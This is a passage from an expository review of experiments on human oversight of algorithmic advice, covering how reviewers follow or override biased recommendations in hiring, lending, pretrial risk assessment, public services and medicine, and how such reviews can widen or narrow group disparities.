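Together, the doctor and the algorithm make fewer errors than either does alone, and the disparity in errors almost vanishes. But patients of type 2 get worse decisions than they did from the doctor alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that a partnership that outperforms both its members can never improve on the unaided person for every type of case, provided the joint error for each type lies between the person's and the algorithm's. For every type to gain, the algorithm would have to be better than the person on all of them, and then the person could only make the algorithm's results worse. At best, the error for type 2 stays at 0.35, which would require the doctor to know exactly when to ignore the algorithm's advice.

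### Simulated overseers

In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making* (2024), Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues simulated a system in which policymakers set the goals and an overseer makes the final decisions. They used a standard data set of 506 Boston housing records. Their model predicted whether house prices were above or below the median, with penalties for favouring records according to the local share of Black residents or the property tax rate.

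They first asked how far an overseer's priorities could differ from the policymakers' if the overseer changed at most 1% of decisions, or about five. A wide range of weights on the two penalties fit within that limit, so it is hard to infer an overseer's values from a few overrides. The effect on fairness may still be small, since five changes move the selection rate of a group of 250 by at most 2 percentage points.

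In the second simulation, the overseer changed randomly chosen decisions to match the recorded outcomes. These corrections were all accurate by the usual standard, but they undid the constraint. The recorded outcomes were unequal, so the fairness measures worsened as the overseer corrected more decisions.

They also split the data between two local overseers. When both pursued the policymakers' goals within their own areas, the imbalance by share of Black residents fell from 6.65 to 5.94, but the imbalance by tax rate rose from 3.40 to 3.88. When they corrected decisions to match recorded outcomes, both imbalances rose, to 7.99 and 3.56. This evidence is weak because most of the differences are no more than twice the standard errors, so some may be due to chance, and every version classified only 45% to 55% of cases correctly, about as well as a coin toss. No real overseers took part in any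 of the three simulations.

### What a study has to measure

Selection rates before and after review can't separate these mechanisms. The change from 60% and 40% to 58% and 42% could come from twenty random overrides among 200 applicants. It could also come from four good ones, if the reviewer reversed two wrong approvals in group A and two wrong rejections in group B. To tell them apart, a study needs:

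- The algorithm's recommendation in every case. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, note that software can record it even when the reviewer doesn't see it.
- The values of d and u for each group, among people with the same recommendation and similar qualifications. A difference between the groups is a sign of selective compliance.
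- What reviewers decide without the algorithm, ideally on randomly assigned cases. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a 20-point gap used to be 10 points or 30.
- Whether the overridden recommendations were wrong. Random overrides hit right and wrong recommendations equally often, while real corrections mostly hit wrong ones.
- What reviewers know and believe about each group. If people in group B with the same recommendation really do default more often, the overrides may be a response to risk. If they don't, and accurate figures for each group change the reviewers' decisions, the cause was probably a false belief.

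A bank can check its officers' overrides less easily when they reject an applicant than when they approve one, because it never learns whether the rejected applicant would have repaid. To check the rejections, it needs an independent assessment or has to set aside a random sample of them and lend anyway.

The effect of an algorithm's advice also depends on timing. Wang and Baiocchi separate the effect of first seeing the advice from the effect of getting used to it, and from any change in how people decide after the advice is removed. Of the 274 randomised trials they reviewed, only 51 dealt with such changes in behaviour.

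Reviewers may also have a limited number of overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) models a caseworker who overrides a recommendation only if the gain is worth more than saving the override for a later case. If every possible gain doubled, the value of saving an override would also double, and the caseworker would override just as often. The override rate therefore doesn't measure how much good the overrides do. The paper also examines records from homelessness services in St. Louis, where overrides towards a type of housing rose when places in it came free, and override rates peaked on Mondays and early in the financial year. A study that compares groups who applied at different times could mistake a shortage of places for bias.

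## Controlled experiments on hiring and lending

Controlled experiments can compare how people decide with and without an algorithm's advice. Those on hiring and lending have produced very different results. In one experiment, American volunteers went along with a biased AI up to 90% of the time. In another, European professionals picked the applicant an AI clearly preferred only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

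### Bankers and HR staff with two kinds of AI

The European experiment comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), wanted the professionals to judge real people whose results were known, so they worked in three steps:

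1. In February 2023, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany played the applicants. To imitate a job, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. To imitate a loan, they decided how much they would return to a lender whose 100 points had earned them 300. They were free to return nothing.
2. The researchers trained models to predict who would do well at each task. A "generic" AI used age, education, income, an interview score, gender and nationality. A "fair" AI used the first four only.
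3. That summer, 1,411 HR and banking professionals each chose between two applicants, twelve times. At random, 460 of them worked alone, 474 saw the fair AI's advice and 477 saw the generic AI's.

The professionals earned points based on their choices, with 100 points worth €4.30. HR staff received 4 points for every correct sum by an applicant they had hired, minus a wage of 100 points, and bankers kept whatever a borrower returned.

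The AI's advice appeared as a grade for each characteristic and an overall grade. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told its users that relying on it might lead them to discriminate, and told users of the fair AI that relying on it ensured they would not discriminate. The second claim was too strong, because a model without gender or nationality can still use proxies for them. The researchers had first tried to protect both gender and nationality by reweighting the training data, but could not get satisfactory results for both at once. Removing the two fields lowered the lending model's accuracy from about 92% to 85%.

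Without AI, the professionals' choices favoured women over men and Germans over Italians, although 51% of the professionals had said beforehand that they preferred male applicants. Their choices were also no better than random, since bankers got back 109 points on average and the average applicant repaid 108.

Advice did not improve these results, because people used it so little. Bankers with the generic AI earned 110 points per loan and would have earned 120 by always following it. This 10-point gap may be somewhat overstated, since the researchers did not test the models on separate data. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The figure would be the same if they followed the AI in one case out of ten and ignored it in the rest.

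The researchers had predicted that the professionals would follow the fair AI more often, but they seldom followed either AI and did so at equal rates. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) presents this as a sign that human oversight alone is insufficient. The professionals also rated the two AIs as equally fair, despite having read how each one worked.

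### What the advice did to bias

Even weak advice changed people's choices. The bias against men disappeared with the fair AI but became a bias against women with the generic AI, under which applicants from Italy also fared worse. The fair AI did not remove the bias against Italians, and German professionals in particular continued to prefer Germans.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the longer account, makes more cautious claims about gender in its results chapter. Both AIs reduced the bias against men, and the reversal into a bias against women appears among male professionals. The paper also gives conflicting accounts of whether the generic AI's preference for Germans influenced Germans or Italians more. The evidence is therefore stronger for the overall direction of the generic AI's influence than for its effect on any one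 group of reviewers.

It is also unclear why the fair AI removed one bias and left the other. It gave no grade for either gender or nationality, so the missing grades cannot fully explain the difference. The notice that came with the AI may have contributed, since reading that an AI helps avoid discrimination could make people more careful whatever it recommends. The experiment could not test this separately because no group saw the notice without the advice.

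Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that human oversight does not prevent discrimination by a generic AI. This holds when overseen decisions are compared with those of professionals working alone, whose choices were less biased against women and Italians. The result would probably differ if the comparison were with an AI deciding alone. Under the override formula given earlier, reviewers who reverse 45% of recommendations in both groups shrink the algorithm's gap to a tenth of its size. The same reversals also remove most of the algorithm's accuracy, and reviewers add any preferences of their own.

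The experiment also tested whether accurate advice can make prejudice more effective, an argument Gaudeul and colleagues take from the economist T. A. Khan. Suppose a woman would do work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a prejudiced manager hires the woman only if she seems at least 2 points better. With a perfect AI, the manager sees a difference of 1 and hires the man. Without it, the manager might misjudge them as 8 and 5 and hire the woman. The experiment showed no sign of this effect. Professionals who had stated a preference for women or for Italians chose them more often, but the preference had about as much influence with an AI as without one. This may be weak evidence about accurate advice that people actually use, because these professionals rarely followed theirs.

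### Loyalty to the employer

The researchers then interviewed 13 of the professionals for an hour each and asked them to think aloud while repeating part of the task. Seven of them, all Italian, later joined group workshops. They generally liked using AI to process data, were less keen on its recommendations, and trusted it least to judge "soft" qualities such as how someone came across in an interview. They were also more willing to accept its advice when little was at stake. One said her bank would probably finance a car on the AI's advice, but not a house.

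When fairness and the company's interests conflicted, the interviewees put the company first. One banker asked whose perspective they should take, and added, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." Others said they would follow company policy even if it favoured certain applicants. Several wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI, and feedback on whether its recommendations had turned out well.

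These interviews suggest that a reviewer might recognise a recommendation as discriminatory and still accept it, because a reviewer who sees it as company policy has no reason to object. This does not explain the experiment's results very well, since its participants had no employer to please and earned money for themselves. Interviews with thirteen volunteers also can't show how common the attitude is.

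Some interviewees believed that they could weigh characteristics in combination while the AI merely added them up. The models did take combinations into account, so this was a poor reason to distrust the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues think their own display encouraged the mistake, because the explanations meant to help people judge the AI showed only a list of pluses and minuses.

### CV screening with a racially biased AI

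In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues studied 528 people recruited online in the United States. Each scenario described a job and showed five male candidates: two white, two from one other group (Black, Asian or Hispanic), and one who was plainly unqualified. Participants had four minutes to pick three for the next stage.

The researchers made the four qualified candidates as equal as they could. ChatGPT wrote the work histories, 40 other people rated them, and the researchers kept the four with the closest ratings for each of 16 occupations. Names and memberships of student or heritage societies signalled each candidate's race.

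The researchers simulated the AI, which let them set its preferences exactly. Participants saw no advice in the first scenario. In the other three, they saw recommendations from a neutral AI, a moderately biased one and a severely biased one, in random order. The severe version recommended both candidates from one group and neither from the other. The moderate version matched the size of the bias that three real language models had shown when ranking CVs, but in some cases reversed its direction.

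Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate had to choose two people from one group and one from the other. The table shows how often white candidates were the majority.

| Share of AI recommendations favouring white candidates | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 41% |
| 0% | 9% | 14% |
| About 25% | 25% | 23% |
| 50% | 49% | 54% |
| About 75% | 75% | 70% |
| 100% | 90% | 85% |

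Participants showed no significant racial preference with no AI or a neutral one. With a moderately biased AI, their choices matched its recommendations almost exactly, whichever group it favoured. Their choices differed significantly from the recommendations only when the bias was severe, and the difference was still small.

The results cover 1,526 scenarios. The researchers discarded about 15% of the original 2,300 because the participant picked the unqualified candidate, and others because of an error in the recommendations shown to the first participants.

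The task limited how much of the AI's bias reviewers could pass on, so the 90% figure does not mean they passed on nearly all of it. The severely biased AI recommended every white candidate and no others, but participants had to pick three people, at least one of whom had to be someone it had not recommended. If 90% of lists contain two white candidates and one other, and 10% contain one white candidate and two others, then 95% of white candidates and 55% of the others are selected. The ratio of these selection rates is 0.58, which is far below the four-fifths threshold but above the ratio of zero for the AI's own recommendations. Some of this improvement comes from the requirement to pick three people, and an employer with only two places might not see it.

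Participants who doubted the AI could still be influenced by its bias. Those who called its recommendations poor were still about 45% less likely to favour white candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only candidates who were not white. Among participants who said the recommendations were unimportant to them, choices shifted by 4% on average when a severe bias matched common stereotypes, but by 49% when it contradicted those stereotypes. They may have recognised the stereotypical bias but missed the less familiar kind. This part of the analysis was exploratory, so it needs further testing.

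### Taking an association test first

Half the design concerned a possible remedy for bias, the implicit association test, which participants took either before or after screening the CVs. The test measures how quickly people sort words and pictures that pair two ideas, here race and social status. Someone who sorts faster when "white" shares a key with "high status" is taken to associate the two. Many employers use such tests in training on unconscious bias.

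Taking the test first made participants about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype. They chose more Black and Hispanic candidates for high-status jobs. In the comparison with Asian candidates, the change came from participants choosing fewer Asian candidates for low-status jobs.

The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests. Task order had a significant overall effect on the gap between high- and low-status jobs, but none of the individual comparisons was significant. People's test scores did not predict their choices either. If the test does help, it may do so by reminding people of stereotypes just before they decide, and a simpler reminder might work as well. The experiment also can't show whether the effect would last beyond the session, which matters to an employer whose staff take a test once and then screen CVs for a year.

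### Noticing a bias and correcting it

Reviewers can hardly correct a systematic bias on purpose if they don't notice it. In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) gave 260 people scores for German and Turkish job applicants and told them an algorithm had produced them. Some participants received biased scores. All participants could edit the scores and then request changes to the final selection.

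About 60% of participants given biased scores did not report noticing the bias, even when the researchers asked about it directly. Yet participants given biased scores changed more scores than those given unbiased ones. People can notice that two similar applicants have different scores, and correct one, without realizing that the algorithm treats a whole group worse. These corrections help the applicants whose files someone notices, but the employer does not learn from them that the algorithm needs fixing.

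Participants with more negative attitudes towards the applicants were more likely to miss the bias. This is a problem for safeguards that depend on individual reviewers, because those most likely to share an algorithm's prejudice may be the least likely to report it. Participants who relied less on the scores noticed the bias more often. It is hard to tell which caused the other, because editing scores makes people look closely at the files, and suspecting bias gives them a reason to edit.

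*Applying XAI to an AI-based system for candidate management* reports another hiring experiment, in which a foreign-race candidate was less likely to be selected if the AI had recommended that person. Participants who saw no AI recommendations chose many foreign-race candidates, while those who saw recommendations tended to choose fewer. The paper suggests algorithm aversion as the reason. If so, an employer can't assume that an algorithm that recommends more minority candidates will lead to more of them being hired.

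### Whether balanced shortlists survive human choice

An algorithm can change which candidates reviewers see instead of advising them. In *What You See Is What You Get?*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2019) asked more than 4,900 American crowd workers to read eight short profiles and rank the best four to recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned male and female names to the profiles and varied how many of the eight were women.

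A balanced list of candidates can make a large difference where one sex is rare. Peng and colleagues put women at 3.5% of American plumbers. If lists of eight plumbers were drawn at random, about three in four would contain no women, so even a completely fair reviewer could not choose a woman from them. When the list had four women and four men, reviewers in many professions chose the two sexes about equally.

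Reviewers still preferred one sex when choosing nannies and obstetrician-gynaecologists from balanced lists, and no amount of over-representing the other sex fully corrected the result. In some professions, the reviewer's own sex also affected the direction and strength of the bias.

Doctors and nannies may be special cases. Choosing one for a friend is more like choosing one as a customer than hiring one for a hospital or an agency, and some patients have personal reasons for wanting a doctor of a particular sex. But the contrast between professions shows that balancing a list of candidates changes who gets considered without changing the reviewer's preference.

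LinkedIn's recruiting tool used a more modest version of this idea. It arranged search results so that each page had the same proportion of women as all the profiles matching the search. A page of results for plumbers would therefore usually still show only men.

### Why one group followed the AI and another did not

The Joint Research Centre's experiment and Wilson and colleagues' differ in almost every respect that could affect how far people trust advice.

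| | Joint Research Centre | Wilson and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | HR and banking professionals | Members of the public |
| Pay | Depended on the chosen applicant's results | Flat fee of $8.65 |
| Candidates | Differed in education, income, age and interview score | Nearly equal on purpose |
| Advice | Grades for each characteristic and overall | Recommended or not |
| Warning about bias | Yes, for the generic AI | None |
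| Followed the strongest advice | About 55% | 85% to 91% |

The use of equally matched candidates is probably the most important difference. Suppose a reviewer thinks an AI picks the better of two candidates 55% of the time. If the reviewer can't separate the candidates, this slight edge is enough to settle the choice every time. Now suppose the reviewer's own reading gives candidate B a 60% chance of being better, and the AI recommends A. If the two judgements are independent, B still has about a 55% chance of being better, so a sensible reviewer ignores the advice. A small change in how alike the candidates seem can therefore move reviewers from almost always following the AI to ignoring it.

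This also limits what Wilson and colleagues' result shows about automation bias. Their AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, so participants could follow its advice without passing over a clearly better CV. The result is still troubling for employers, because many real shortlists contain several people who could do the job, and a biased tie-breaker will favour the same group each time.

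The professionals mostly ignored the AI's good advice, even though they would have earned more by following it. The extra pay was small, however. Following the generic AI throughout would have earned a banker about 43 cents more, and following the fair AI would have earned an HR professional about 22 cents more. Participants also complained that they got no feedback on how well they or the AI had done, so they had little chance to learn that its recommendations were better than their own choices. In the American experiment, the flat fee and the four-minute limit gave people little reason to study the CVs closely.

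The display may also have mattered. A recommendation without an explanation gives a reviewer nothing specific to dispute, but the Joint Research Centre's participants could see, for example, that the AI had given little weight to an interview they considered important. They had also just listed their own preferences and seen them in the same format as the AI's, which drew attention to every disagreement.

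Professional experience could have made people more confident in their own judgement, and the professionals did report being fairly confident. In Wilson and colleagues' data, hiring experience made no clear difference to how people responded to the AI, but this is a weak test because few of the participants were likely to have been professional recruiters. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to change one feature at a time, for example by giving professionals the near-equal CVs and paying only half of them for good choices.

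### From the experiment to the workplace

Random assignment shows that the advice changed people's choices. It is much harder to say how large the change would be in an office, partly because the participants' unaided choices look unusual. In a 2004 field experiment that Wilson and colleagues cite, applications with white-sounding names got 50% more callbacks from real employers than those with Black-sounding names, but Wilson and colleagues' own participants showed no significant racial preference without AI. The Joint Research Centre's professionals favoured women, and the unaided participants in the experiment on foreign-race candidates chose many of those candidates.

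Attitudes may have improved since 2004, as Wilson and colleagues suggest. People may also behave better when they know that researchers are watching and the choice has no consequences for them. Either way, the AI's effect depends on how biased reviewers are without it. If they are already even-handed, a biased AI can only make their decisions worse, and a fair one has nothing to correct. A fair AI might help much more among managers who discriminate as those real employers did, provided they followed it.

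The tasks also leave out most of what a recruiter does. Adding up numbers for five minutes does not represent a real job well, and professionals in the follow-up workshops pointed out that income is not very relevant to hiring. Recruiters normally meet candidates, discuss them with colleagues and may have to defend a choice months later. If the interviewees' loyalty to their employers is typical, instructions from managers could matter more than anything tested in these experiments. A company that tells its staff to trust the software might see far more than 55% agreement.

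Participants in these experiments could not choose whether to see the advice, and they made decisions only during the session. Staff who use a system for months can learn where it fails, or stop checking it. They may also be free to search for candidates without it, like the Danish recruiters in the records Kaya and Bogers analysed.

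## Controlled experiments on criminal risk, public services and medicine

Court records show which defendants released before trial later missed a hearing or were arrested again. Researchers can therefore check people's judgments against actual outcomes, which experiments on hiring rarely allow. They can measure how much a risk score changes those judgments, whether it makes them more accurate, and whether it changes them equally for Black and white defendants.

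### Predicting risk before trial

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) recruited 554 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Each participant read 25 short profiles of real defendants and estimated, in steps of 10%, the chance that the person would miss court or be arrested if released. Participants earned more money for more accurate estimates. The profiles gave the defendant's age, offence, criminal record, race and sex. Just over half the participants also saw a risk score from a model that used the same information except race and sex.

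The model was about as good as the tools courts use. About 67% of the time, it gave a higher score to a defendant who broke the terms of release than to one who did not. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) cites a review of six pretrial tools in which this figure ranged from 64% to 73%.

Green and Chen measured the score's influence on the estimates for each defendant:

influence = (average with score − average without) / (score − average without)

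Suppose people estimate a defendant's risk at 30% without seeing the score, the score is 40%, and people who see it estimate 36%. The score's influence is then 0.6, where 0 means ignoring the score and 1 means copying it. The average influence was 0.61, so participants gave the score more weight than their own judgement.

The score had the same influence for both races when it was lower than people's unaided estimate, but when it was higher, its influence was 0.68 for Black defendants and 0.54 for white ones. The effect on the estimates was small, because the score was only 11 points higher on average in these cases. It raised estimates by 7.5 points for Black defendants and 6.3 for white ones. The difference between these increases was not statistically significant when Green and Chen averaged the estimates for each defendant. It was significant when they counted every estimate separately,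 but that test probably overstates the certainty because each participant made 25 estimates.

They also compared participants' final estimates with the score. Participants went above the score for 30% of Black defendants and 22% of white defendants, and below it for 29% of Black defendants and 37% of white defendants. On average, their estimates were 2.4 points above the score for Black defendants and 0.2 points below it for white defendants. Race did not significantly predict these differences once the analysis included the defendant's age, offence and record. Participants raised the estimate for people with many arrests and convictions, although the score had already counted them, and Black defendants had more of both on average.

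Human review widened the racial gap by 2.6 points compared with the score alone. This could happen even if the score didn't make people more biased. Someone who gives the score 60% of the weight still gives their own view 40%, so if that view is harsher on Black defendants than the score is, the final estimate will also be harsher than the score.

The score made participants more accurate. Without it, they put the risk at 50% or more for 17.7% of the defendants who went on to keep the terms of release. This false positive rate fell to 14.8% among participants who saw the score, but would have been 10.1% using the score alone. Seeing the score reduced the rate by a similar proportion for Black and white defendants, but it was still 18.3% for Black defendants and 9.0% for white defendants.

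The experiment gave people little chance to improve on the score, because the profiles contained no relevant information that the model lacked. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that a judge may notice signs of remorse or a gang tattoo, which the tool cannot take into account. Fatigue or a defendant's manner may also sway a judge.

### From a prediction to a decision

A judge who knows the risk still has to weigh it against the defendant's liberty. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether seeing a risk score changes how people weigh risk as well as how they estimate it. They assigned 1,040 people to pretrial cases and 1,100 to applications for government home improvement loans. In each setting, some participants saw a score and others did not. Three-quarters made yes-or-no decisions,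 and the rest estimated risks. The researchers used these estimates to infer how risky each case had seemed to the people making decisions.

In the pretrial cases, people with the score reacted more strongly to differences in risk. These figures follow from the curves that Green and Chen fitted to the decisions:

| Perceived risk | Chance of detention without the score | With the score |
|---|---|---|
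| 30% | 28% | 22% |
| 60% | 70% | 79% |

The two curves cross at a perceived risk of about 42%. The score helped defendants below that point and hurt those above it. Since participants saw Black defendants as riskier on average, fewer Black defendants benefited.

The detention rate fell from 47.7% to 45.5% for Black defendants and from 38.7% to 35.9% for white defendants. Green and Chen report that the gap between the two groups grew from 8.8 percentage points to 10.4, but the rates they give for each group imply a smaller rise, from 9.0 to 9.6. In a simulation, the change in how people weighed risk widened the gap by 1.9 points on its own. The same change also lowered detention in both groups and made decisions match defendants' later behaviour more closely, so whether it did harm depends on whether the gap or the number of people in jail matters more.

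The loan results look worse. The score cut the average estimate of default risk from 38.5% to 24.3%, which should have led to many more approvals, but the rejection rate stayed about the same (22.1% without the score and 23.1% with it). Green and Chen conclude that the score made people more cautious at every level of risk, and calculate that this cancelled an expected drop of about 7 percentage points in the rejection rate. The loan data did not record race, but the programme in the scenario was for people on low incomes, who would lose most from such caution.

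Part of that effect may come from the experiment's design. Different people made the estimates and the decisions, and only the estimators earned a bonus for accuracy. If the people making decisions paid less attention to the score, the loans looked less safe to them than Green and Chen assumed, and they may not have become more cautious at all. The researchers had a good reason to separate the tasks, though, because asking people to estimate a risk just before they decide would itself draw their attention to risk.

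### Volunteers and judges

These participants were not judges, and *The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions and its Analysis* (2021) notes that online workers are not representative of experts and that most such experiments ask for predictions rather than real decisions. Judges may also trust a tool less than online workers do. Green and Chen cite a survey in which fewer than 10% of judges thought a statistical tool could predict risk better than they could.

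Green and Chen cite research showing that judges share many of other people's cognitive and racial biases. They also cite an experiment in which 340 judges sentenced defendants in simulated cases. Seeing a risk assessment made the judges more likely to imprison a defendant of low socioeconomic status and less likely to imprison one of high status. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, such tools have so far had at most modest effects on decisions in actual courts.

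### Why another experiment found a small effect

Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019), in *Human Decision Making with Machine Assistance*, found that people rarely changed their minds after seeing a program's prediction. The researchers asked 103 Americans whether each of 50 defendants from Broward County, Florida, would commit another crime within two years. Participants answered, saw the program's prediction and learned that it was right 68% of the time, and then answered again. They changed 390 of 5,150 answers, or 7.6%.

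That figure is compatible with an influence of 0.61 because the two measure different things. A person who moves from 20% to 38% after seeing a score of 50% has given the score 60% of the weight, but would still answer "no" to a yes-or-no question. Also, 72% of participants' first answers already agreed with the program, so there was nothing to change. When they disagreed, participants switched to the program's answer in 340 of 1,458 cases, or 23%. This is still modest, perhaps because people are reluctant to drop an answer they have just committed to.

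Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report that the advice worked more strongly towards leniency, since 260 of the changes were towards predicting no new crime and only 130 were towards predicting one. But participants had many more chances to move in the lenient direction:

| The program's prediction | Disagreements before advice | After advice | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new crime | 1,149 | 939 | 18% |
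| New crime | 309 | 229 | 26% |

People yielded to the harsher advice slightly more often, as a share of the cases where they disagreed with the algorithm. The same problem arises whenever researchers compare overrides between groups, because a reviewer who seldom disagrees with the algorithm about a group will make few changes for that group, however willing they are to follow the advice.

Bonuses affected the answers more than the advice did. When participants lost the most money for wrongly predicting a crime, they predicted crimes 6.8 points less often, even before seeing any advice. When they lost the most for failing to predict one, they predicted crimes 10.9 points more often. Paying them to agree with the program roughly doubled the share of answers they changed, while paying for correct answers or revealing the outcome after each case made no clear difference. Each of these conditions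 had only 20 participants, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. The profiles did not mention race, so the results don't show whether the advice affected a racial gap.

### Selective adherence in public services

If people follow advice only some of the time, it matters who the advice is about when they follow it. In experiments about teachers, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc studied this question separately from automation bias.

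To test for automation bias, the researchers showed participants a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence about the same teacher. The prediction came from either an algorithm or a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, and a second experiment gave the same result. Participants might still defer too much to both sources, because the comparison tests only whether they defer more to an algorithm than to an expert.

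The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background to test for selective adherence. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of low performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The source of the prediction, algorithm or expert, again made no significant difference. The bias therefore lay in how people received advice from either source, so replacing an expert with a neutral algorithm would not remove it.

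Suppose an algorithm wrongly predicts low performance for 20 of 100 minority teachers and 20 of 100 other teachers. If officials accept 60% of these predictions for the minority teachers and 40% for the other teachers, 12 minority teachers and 8 other teachers receive an undeserved poor rating. An audit of the algorithm alone would find no difference between the groups.

*‘Just like I thought’* reports an experiment in which Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations did not increase their trust. People have good reason to trust a source more when it reaches a conclusion they reached independently, so this pattern is not in itself a sign of prejudice. But it limits how well a fair system can correct officers' bias, because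 they are least likely to follow the system when it contradicts their biased intuition. The same habit would protect people from a biased system when the officer's intuition is sound.

The experiment on teachers is more direct evidence of discrimination than the other experiment, because the researchers varied the teacher's ethnicity themselves. The result would matter more if working officials, who have to answer for their decisions, behaved the same way.

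### Unequal gains in medicine

Medicine accounts for 149 of the 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, far more than any other field. Some test whether a tool helps dermatologists or radiologists find disease in images. These tools advise doctors for the benefit of patients, and an average over all patients can hide which of them gain most.

Suppose a tool diagnoses 70% of skin conditions correctly on both lighter and darker skin. These figures are invented:

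| | Doctor alone | Doctor with the tool | Tool alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter skin | 40% | 60% | 70% |
| Darker skin | 36% | 50% | 70% |
| Gap (points) | 4 | 10 | 0 |

Diagnoses improve for patients with lighter and darker skin, but the gap between the two groups more than doubles. The tool treats both groups equally, but doctors accept more of its correct suggestions for patients with lighter skin, perhaps because they have seen more such cases and can more easily tell when a suggestion is right. Withdrawing the tool would restore the smaller gap by worsening care for both groups, which is the levelling down that Mittelstadt and colleagues object to. It would be better to help doctors recognise good advice about darker skin.

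A real tool may also be less accurate for one group. Frequent false alarms cause alert fatigue, in which doctors start to ignore warnings. If most of the false alarms concern one group, doctors may learn to dismiss true alarms for that group as well.

### Bias that outlasts the advice

People may absorb an algorithm's errors and repeat them when it is no longer there. Wang and Baiocchi define a "skilling effect" to measure this:

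skilling effect = result after the advice is withdrawn − result if the person had never had it

The effect is positive if people have learned something useful from the algorithm, and negative if they have lost a skill or picked up a bias.

Suppose a doctor working alone misses 20 of every 100 skin cancers on darker skin. The doctor then works for months with a tool that is poor at spotting them, and misses 30. After the hospital removes the tool, the doctor still misses 28, 8 more than at the start, having learned to look for the signs the tool used.

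A common trial design would hide most of this harm. If researchers show the advice for a random half of each doctor's cases, they will compare 30 missed cancers with the advice to 28 without it and conclude that the tool adds 2 missed cancers per 100, when it really adds 10. Wang and Baiocchi recommend randomising the doctors instead. Some have the tool throughout, some never have it, and others start or stop using it at different times. Comparing doctors who stopped using the tool with those who never had it shows how much of its effect remains after they stop.

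The same doubt applies to the experiments on criminal risk. Green and Chen gave each participant either the score or no score, so the advice could not affect their comparison group, but the task took only about 20 minutes. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues compared people's answers before and after advice on each case. By the thirtieth case, a participant had seen the program's prediction 29 times. If people gradually learned to answer as the program would, they would change fewer of their first answers, and the 7.6% would understate the program's influence.

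If developers retrain an algorithm on officials' decisions, bias can pass in both directions between the officials and the algorithm. Suppose that officials deciding alone would produce a 10-point gap between two groups, that the algorithm's recommendations have a 20-point gap, and that officials give those recommendations 60% of the weight. Their decisions then have a 16-point gap, and so does the retrained algorithm. If the officials' own judgement never changed, repeated retraining would bring the gap back down to 10 points. But if their judgement also moves a fifth of the way towards their latest decisions each round, the officials and the algorithm settle at about 12.3 points. Switching the algorithm off would not restore the original 10-point gap. A trial that keeps the algorithm fixed, as Wang and Baiocchi assume, can't detect this feedback.

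### Which gaps widened

The experiments use different baselines, so their results do not add up to a single effect of human review.

| Comparison | Experiment | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| People with a score and people alone | Green and Chen, predictions | Slightly larger increases in estimated risk for Black defendants; no difference in the decreases |
| People with a score and people alone | Green and Chen, detention decisions | Widened slightly, while detention fell for both groups |
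| People before and after advice | Grgić-Hlača and colleagues | Race not measured |
| People with a score and the score alone | Green and Chen, predictions | Widened by 2.6 points |
| Advice from an algorithm and from an expert | Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, teachers | No significant difference in selective adherence |

None of these experiments found that a gap narrowed, but none tested advice designed to narrow one. Green and Chen built their scores to resemble existing tools and left race out of the model. The Joint Research Centre's hiring experiment did include an AI meant to be fair, but it removed only one of the professionals' two biases. An experiment on detention could run the same kind of test by giving some participants the ordinary score and others a compliance-robust score like those Ge and colleagues simulated for judges in Virginia.

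## Randomised trials in working institutions

Some courts and universities have let researchers randomly assign which files come with an algorithm's advice, or which advice they come with. The files in each group are then alike on average, so if the decisions differ by more than chance would explain, the advice must be the cause. The decision-makers are also doing their real jobs, which removes one of the main doubts about experiments with online volunteers.

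Such a trial still can't reveal the results of decisions that nobody made. If a judge demands cash bail from a man who can't pay, he stays in jail, and nobody learns whether he would have come back to court if released without paying. The trials also rarely include cases that the algorithm decides alone. Statisticians have partly got around both problems in their analysis of a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin.

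### Bail hearings in Dane County

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history, but not race or sex, to score the risk that someone awaiting trial will miss court or commit a new crime. It also flags a raised risk of violent crime. A local formula turns the scores into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return.

In the trial that Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, a clerk numbered the cases as they arrived. Court staff calculated the scores for every case but gave the judge the printout only if the case number was even. The judge also had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and sometimes heard from the defence about the person's job and family. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019, and the early results cover the first hearings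 of 1,891 people.

The judge made the same choice as the tool in 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation and in 75.5% of cases when shown it. Most of the agreement would therefore have happened anyway, and a court that counted it all as compliance would greatly overstate the tool's influence.

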